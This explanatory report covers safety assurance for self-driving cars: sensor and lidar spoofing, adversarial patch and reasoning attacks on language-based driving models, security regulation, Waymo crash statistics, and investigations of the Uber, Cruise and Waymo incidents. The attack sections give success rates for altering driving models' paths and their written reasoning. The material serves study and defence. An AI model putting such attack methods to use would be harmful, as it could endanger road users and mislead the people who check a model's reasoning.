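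Newer lidars are harder to attack. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting the scan. Some also mark their pulses so that the sensor can reject light from other sources. Manufacturers introduced this marking to stop lidars interfering with one another, but it also blocks most spoofing. Sato and colleagues designed an attack that got past it. On the moving car, this attack succeeded every time only until the car was 40 metres away. If the object reappeared at that point, the car in the calculation above could still stop. Stronger marking would either shorten the sensor's range or need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

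Sensor fusion, the step in which the car combines data from its sensors, also affects whether an erased object leads to a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces each attack through the car's software. Erasing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision if the fusion relies mainly on lidar and the attacker keeps the object hidden at close range. Other lidar attacks slow detection or disturb the car's estimate of its own movement until the car leaves the road.

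Engineers have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If either the camera or the lidar alone can trigger braking, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. If the car brakes only when both agree, fooling one is enough to hide the pedestrian. SMIRK, the simulated braking system with the published safety case, brakes only if its camera network confirms a radar detection, so fooling the camera would be enough to keep it from braking.

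### Driving models that use language

Some recent end-to-end models take camera images and produce written reasoning as well as a path. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two of them, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, in closed-loop tests, where each of the model's actions changes what its cameras show next. Such attacks are harder than fooling a network on a fixed set of images, because the car can recover from a single bad decision.

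| Target of the attack | Success on Alpamayo1 | Success on Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The path | 72% | 48% |
| The content of the written reasoning | 48% to 62% | 40% to 44% |

The attacks sometimes slowed the models' reasoning but never suppressed it entirely. The newer model resisted changes to its path and reasoning better but was easier to slow down, which *ReasonBreak* tentatively attributes to extra reinforcement learning. The percentages measure changed outputs rather than crashes, although successful attacks typically led to new safety violations. The results also weaken one argument for these models, that people can read and check their reasoning. If an attacker can alter the reasoning, an assessor can't treat it as independent evidence of why the car chose its path.

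*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests printed patches on several open-source models of this kind in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario the patch is meant to hide a pedestrian at a crossing, and in the other to disturb steering on a highway. All the models use cameras alone, so there is no lidar or radar data to check the images against. It would be premature to apply either study's results to a commercial car that has other sensors and a separate check on its planned path. Experience with road signs suggests that such additions can make a great difference, but that their effect has to be tested.

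### What the security rules cover

Carmakers' main security standard is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under it, engineers analyse threats, rate and treat the risks, and continue monitoring after the car is sold. Stroud (2026), in *PAS 11281*, describes it as a general framework that gives no guidance on specific controls. If that is right, manufacturers must decide whether altered road signs are a threat worth analysing. Stroud has an interest in pointing out this gap, because he co-wrote a British code of practice that he presents as filling it, but a general framework would naturally leave such a gap.

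UN Regulation No. 155 is legally binding and has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the text as amended to January 2025, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its security management system. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this work.

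For security, then, a form of assurance really is a legal precondition wherever the regulation applies. Whether it has to include adversarial inputs is much less clear. An annex lists the threats that every manufacturer must consider, such as break-ins to company servers and forged software updates. It doesn't mention machine learning or altered signs. These are the nearest entries:

| Threat in the annex | Protection listed | Does it fit? |
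|---|---|---|
| Forged messages, for example from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify that messages are authentic | Poorly, because an ordinary road sign carries nothing to verify |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The threat could include lidar spoofing, but the protection would not stop a laser |
| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet at the gearbox | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Poorly, because someone who alters a sign never touches the car |

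The annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which is close to sensor fusion, but as a way to counter the falsification of records such as mileage. SAE's *UN R155* (2023) records a debate that year over the entry on forged messages, but the debate was about cryptographic authentication rather than cameras.

However, the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another protection if the listed one is not sufficient. An authority could use those words to demand tests with altered signs. The regulation defines its subject in terms of cyber threats to electronic components, so a manufacturer could reply that a sticker on public property is not covered. That reply is weaker now that attacks have been published, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes adversarial machine learning among the vulnerabilities of AI in autonomous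 driving. The regulation does not specify how many attacks a detector must withstand, so two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence.

### Bringing a threat into the safety case

Security-informed safety means examining how attacks could make a system unsafe and including the findings in its safety case. The British code of practice PAS 11281 explains how to do this. Its first edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), gives the reason in the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe".

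An ordinary hazard analysis traces a cause, such as a broken cable, to a hazard and then to an accident, and places barriers along that route. PAS 11281 adds a second route to the same hazard, in which a threat exploits a vulnerability. For the woman between the vans, the hazard is still that the car does not brake. According to BSI, attacks typically create no new hazards, but they change how likely existing ones are, and a hazard that engineers had dismissed as incredible can become plausible.

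Engineers can't assign a reliable frequency to attacks, so BSI suggests stating what kind of attacker the system can withstand, on a scale from 1 to 5. A level 4 attacker can spend several person-weeks on a system and use every publicly available tool. A level 5 attacker, such as a hostile state, can spend several person-years and develop new methods. In the safety case, the developer might then claim that the car still detects a pedestrian in time when a level 4 attacker has altered the scene. To provide evidence for this claim, testers with comparable time and tools would attack the complete car.

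Attacks can also undermine safety arguments that rely on independent barriers. Even if a camera and a lidar fail independently in ordinary traffic, an attacker who disables the lidar raises the car's miss rate to that of the camera alone. An attacker with enough resources might deceive both. The developer therefore has to show that the two sensors are hard to attack together, which tests in ordinary traffic cannot establish.

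The safety case also needs more frequent revision, because a new tool may let a novice carry out attacks that only a specialist could before, even if the car has not changed. Developers can respond by training the detector on altered images, though this may reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

The revised edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), covers both physical and cyber risks to safety. BSI's scope statement explicitly includes computer vision that reads road signs, which the annex to the UN regulation does not mention. But PAS 11281 contains only recommendations, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless an authority or a customer requires it.

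### Covering the sign instead

Anyone can hide a stop sign with a bin bag in ten seconds. This costs almost nothing and works on human drivers and every make of car. An elaborate attack with the same effect therefore probably adds little risk, particularly if the car also has a map. This argument is much weaker for attacks that make the perception system miss a parked car or a pedestrian, because they have no equivalent as simple as a bin bag.

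One reply is that drivers notice a covered sign and somebody reports it, whereas stickers that mislead only a machine may look like graffiti and stay up for months.

A more important reply is that every car in a fleet may run the same software and so make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. BSI warns that a shared vulnerability can cause hazardous situations across a whole class of systems. The tests on commercial cars give this some support, because an attack that worked on one model did so every time, and anyone with the design could print another copy. The tests also suggest that attacks do not always carry over between models, since neither of the two successful attacks worked on the other car that reads stop signs.

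Someone also has to put up every copy, and a lidar attack needs equipment beside the road. Neither attack could spread as fast as a forged software update, which might reach thousands of cars at once and leave their insurer to cover all the losses at the same time. Shared software also helps the operator, since one update can correct the whole fleet once someone notices the attack.

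## Evidence from miles driven on public roads

Every mile that a driverless fleet covers on public roads tests the whole car, with its sensors, networks, monitors and brakes working together in real traffic. With enough miles, researchers can calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The rarer the type of crash, the more miles they need.

### 275 million miles without a death

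Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05) (about 3) by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driving this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

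Proving that a fleet is safer than humans usually takes far more driving. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over a distance in which human drivers would have H deaths, the fleet will have about 0.8H, and chance typically moves that count up or down by the square root of 0.8H. For the gap of 0.2H to stand out from chance with 95% confidence, it has to be at least 1.645 times as large as that typical movement:

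0.2H ≥ 1.645 × √(0.8H)

This gives H = 54 deaths, or about 5 billion miles. At that distance, the fleet would pass the test only about half the time, because its death count is as likely to be above 0.8H as below it. Raising the chance of passing to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 2.49, which increases the distance to about 11 billion miles. Larger improvements can be proved in fewer miles. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would need about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

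Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, estimated that demonstrating safety by driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the lowest of these distances, but by carrying passengers, so the public took the risk before the evidence was available.

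### Waymo's count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. Waymo publishes these mileage figures and takes its crash counts from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, under a Standing General Order. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

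The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this benchmark by giving more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury count, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

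| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same distance | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

A ratio of 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The counts and intervals in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

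The serious-injury result is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and lists a case as "unknown" until it has the report, so the count may rise. But even with ten more serious crashes, the ratio would be about 0.22.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. There is no good comparison for these minor collisions because nobody has reliable figures for how often human drivers have them.

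Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The company applies the same methods to its newer data, but peer reviewers have not examined the latest crash counts.

### A recount by outsiders

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and have submitted it to a journal.

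They adjusted for under-reporting by lowering the driverless crash count rather than raising the human one. They read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including those they marked "maybe".

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
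|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The last two intervals include 1, so these data don't show whether Waymo's cars were better than human drivers at avoiding crashes with cyclists or hits from behind. Waymo's longer record is clearer on cyclists, with 9 injury crashes compared with 65 for human drivers.

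The result depends heavily on the crashes that Teoh and colleagues left out. Counting all 372 Waymo crashes would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. Their own check suggests a smaller error, since 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable across all companies had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

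Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements in the recount, but they relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows how much the wording of such descriptions can matter. He had a language model read the same kind of reports and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle. The model gave the same answer in only 7, though Jang had told it to use contact points alone. Human readers may be less swayed by a company's framing, but Teoh and colleagues had no other account of the crashes to compare.

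### Streets, empty seats and old cars

The two studies' results differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weaker result might be due to inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable. The human benchmarks suggest another cause. This table gives human injury crashes per million miles.

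| City | Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected for under-reporting | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The under-reporting correction explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from geography, although the periods also differ. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. A local benchmark is fairer in principle, but in San Francisco the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

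The comparison least favourable to Waymo still puts its injury crash rate 47% below that of human drivers, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco against an uncorrected regional rate of 1.27. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, but not a precise figure for how many fewer.

Neither study could adjust for every factor that affects crash rates. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody has human mileage broken down by speed limit. Waymo also lacks human mileage by time of day. This may make its record look worse by comparison, because crash rates are higher late at night and a taxi service may do more of its driving then.

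Empty cars make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, the Waymo vehicle had no one in it. Jang found that occupancy explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This supports the overall reduction, but it doesn't show how well the cars protect their passengers.

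The benchmark also includes old cars without automatic braking, and drunk or distracted drivers. Waymo responds that a study of insurance claims found nearly as large a reduction when the comparison was limited to recent models. It says it includes drunk and distracted drivers because it wants to measure the change from current driving, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but don't accept that a lower crash rate than humans makes a fleet "safe". A regulator who wants every self-driving car to match a careful driver will need a different benchmark.

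### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse and says it has driven too few miles to compare them separately. This claim can be checked against the human data that Teoh and colleagues collected. Over 222 billion miles, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice the RAND figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

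At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal involvements over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could then claim a statistically significant difference only if its cars had been in no more than one, including crashes that other drivers caused. Even more miles would probably be needed, because the human figure includes faster roads than Waymo typically uses, and a benchmark for comparable roads would be lower. Waymo's caution therefore seems right. The steep fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the road record doesn't yet establish one.

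Quartz (2026) reported a similar caveat from analysts, who also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Fleets without a usable crash rate

Calculating a crash rate requires both crash counts and mileage, but US federal rules require operators to report only crashes. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted driverless crashes that might merit a police report, finding 41 at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 64 at Waymo. They could not say which fleet was safer because they had no comparable mileage for Cruise.

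Mileage can become public when a regulator asks for it. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco because California's regulators had collected their mileage. At that stage, Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million, far too few to assess rates of serious injury.

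Tesla is now in much the same position, with nearly 2 million unsupervised miles driven by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News. At the average rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about three police-reported injury crashes over that distance. If Tesla's cars had none, that would be just enough to show that they are no worse than human drivers, and a single injury crash would make the evidence insufficient. Human drivers would have only 0.4 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even a record of none could not yet show that Tesla's cars are better at avoiding them. Tesla's supervised system has driven many more miles, but those miles can't provide the missing evidence because the person in the driver's seat prevents some of the crashes.

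Baidu reported that its vehicles had driven more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) autonomously by the end of October, though not all of that distance was driverless. Its chief executive, Robin Li, claims that its taxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to IT之家. To check that claim, outsiders would need the driverless mileage, a list of crashes by severity and a benchmark for the same Chinese streets. The American reporting order does not provide the crash list because it does not apply in China.

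Even in the United States, the crash reports have gaps. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and some companies had blacked out the entire text. Without a description, a researcher cannot judge whether a crash was serious enough to compare with police data, even if the mileage is known. NHTSA also raised the property damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date may only reflect the new rule.

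Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate, so he didn't need mileage data. He found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

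But these findings don't show which operators are safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. They also depend on how companies fill in the form. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might mistake one company's record for the industry's.

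### What a good fleet record leaves open

A low crash rate reflects the whole service, including its maps, cautious speeds, remote staff and choice of streets. Seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles is an excellent result, but it doesn't measure how often the camera network missed a pedestrian whom the lidar detected or who stepped back in time. If a supplier sold the same network to a carmaker whose cars had no lidar, the record would not apply to those cars.

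Waymo's safety record combines miles from all its software releases. Waymo argues that recent versions dominate the data because most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely combine different versions of features such as automatic braking. The combined figure is fair evidence of whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it is a weaker guide to the next release, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in unintended ways.

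A bad release may also take a long time to show up in road data. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter and, at its past rate, would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance. A release that made them 50% more frequent would probably be noticeable within a quarter. Serious crashes are much rarer, at about one every two quarters. If a release tripled that rate, there would still be a one-in-five chance of no serious crashes in a quarter.

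For new releases Waymo relies on its safety case, so confidence in the next version rests mainly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

One of the researchers who reworked the RAND problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, that safe miles add to an assessor's existing confidence, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a car is either almost perfectly safe or twice as deadly as human drivers, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. An assessor who began with a 10% suspicion that the car was deadly should now put the chance at about 1%. One who began at 50% should still put it at 10%. After a software update, both should move back towards their starting points unless they have a reason, other than the old miles, to believe that the new version is at least as safe.

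A new city raises the same difficulty. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and none of its five areas has appreciable snow. Early figures from a new city are nearly useless because they include so few crashes. When Teoh and colleagues looked at Austin, Waymo had driven about 555,000 miles there and had two police-reportable crashes, 3% above the human rate. The true rate could have been between one-eighth and nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

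## What crash investigations found

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. None of these events was a collision, so they don't count towards the company's injury crash rate. Crash rates also don't show what happened in the seconds before each crash, which investigators can often reconstruct from the car's recorded data. They can find out what the sensors picked up, how the software classified it and what the planner did next, and then ask which assurance step would have exposed the weakness earlier.

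### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk where she was crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, reconstructed how the software had classified the woman and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

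| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
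| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, which left ample room to stop. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As she walked steadily across the road, the software kept reclassifying her, each time treating her as a new object with no history and usually assuming that she was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed that she was travelling along her lane, as a car or cyclist would. The NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians, though by the NTSB's own description the software could predict such a crossing for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It could not do so for her because it never classified her as a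 pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert until the second was over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

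A rough calculation suggests that the lost second mattered less than the limits on braking. The car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. If it had started braking immediately but increased the braking only as fast as Uber allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, and braking that hard at once would have stopped it just in time or left only a low-speed impact. Volvo's simulations support this. In them, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked.

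Uber's system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. Under the standards, the problem was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, so a search for broken parts would not have found it. The kind of analysis ISO 21448 now requires might have found it, if someone had listed "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" as a scenario and tested what happened to the prediction when the label changed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that had not been enough to reveal the problem. In 37 earlier crashes and incidents at Uber's test sites, no test car had hit a pedestrian.

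The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. But the NTSB also traced her inattention to the company. Uber's self-driving division had no working safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and checking that safeguards work. It had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed recordings of its operators. The car's design relied entirely on the operator to respond in an emergency, and the company had not adequately assessed the risk that she would stop paying attention. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

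### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which slowed only marginally before it hit her too. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the robotaxi had correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the other car until the first impact, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted what happened.

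The software then classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. Instead of making an emergency stop, the car drove towards the outermost lane and dragged the woman 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision: the software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

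The car's minimal risk manoeuvre was to pull over, which is sensible after a scraped door because it clears the road, but dangerous if somebody is lying in front of the car or under it. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November, and NHTSA quotes the company as explaining that the fault could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The fallback itself lacked a hazard analysis. Engineers could have asked what the manoeuvre would do if the collision detector misclassified the impact, and required the car to stay put unless there was good evidence that its path was clear.

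Cruise then failed to tell officials clearly what had happened. In meetings with regulators, its staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging. Transmission problems prevented some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the episode for Cruise, did not find that the company had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise acknowledged that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because of this omission. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

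Omitting the dragging was a safety failure as well as a breach of trust. Another driver had caused the first impact, so an official who knew only about that had little reason to restrict Cruise's cars. But any other car with the same software might have repeated the dragging the next day. The permits stayed in force for three weeks, and the recall came two weeks after that.

Much of what outsiders know about the crash comes from investigators Cruise paid. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had to base his analysis on Quinn Emanuel's report and a redacted version of Exponent's.

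### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way if it is holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and the car drove on.

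Waymo did not say whether the changed part was a learned one, though its forecasts of other road users come from a learned model. Either way, the case shows that changing one component can make a harmless feature elsewhere dangerous. Stopped school buses are a familiar scenario. Waymo either tested the release on too few encounters with them or ran tests that failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By then, NHTSA had opened its own evaluation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped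 school bus* (2025).

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had committed at least four more violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were operating, but Waymo had refused.

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases, which had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before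 the Waymo car.

The recall had addressed software that made the car drive off on its own, and that fix may have worked as intended in this case, but the human fallback failed. A safety case for the service would need evidence of how often remote staff answer such questions wrongly, just as it needs a miss rate for the detector. It might also need a rule that the car stays stopped while its cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever remote staff answer. Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

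In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may have made violations less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even if the rate of violations fell by two-thirds, and allowing for school holidays, more of them could have occurred in the later period. Determining whether the update helped would require the incident count, which NHTSA has withheld, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

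Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. NHTSA has made no finding yet. The NTSB opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) explains that the NTSB can recommend changes but not order them.

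### A child, a flood and a closed freeway lane

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

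If that account is right, the detector worked, and the remaining question is whether the car was going too fast beforehand. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, recorded in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking equally hard from the same point at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's comparison seems to assume a human driver in the same position at the same speed. If so, it measures reactions and leaves out whether a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing children and a crossing guard. The assurance element at issue is a requirement for how the planner handles places where a child might be out of sight, and nobody has yet established whether Waymo's was adequate.

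Two recalls from the same spring also concern how the car responds to what it perceives. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. In the other recall, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May. Waymo kept its cars off freeways until late June, when it had begun to install an update.

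In both recalls, Waymo narrowed the ODD first and corrected the software afterwards. Narrowing the ODD reduces risk quickly and doesn't require proving anything about a retrained network first. The Austin school district had also asked Waymo to do this, but Waymo chose to rely on a software fix instead.

### Why these cases cannot stand for the rest

All these cases came to light because something had gone wrong. They prove that certain failures can happen, but don't show how common they are or which company is safest. Waymo appears often partly because it drives the most and has to file its recalls publicly. The cases also can't show how many crashes good assurance has prevented, because prevented crashes aren't investigated.

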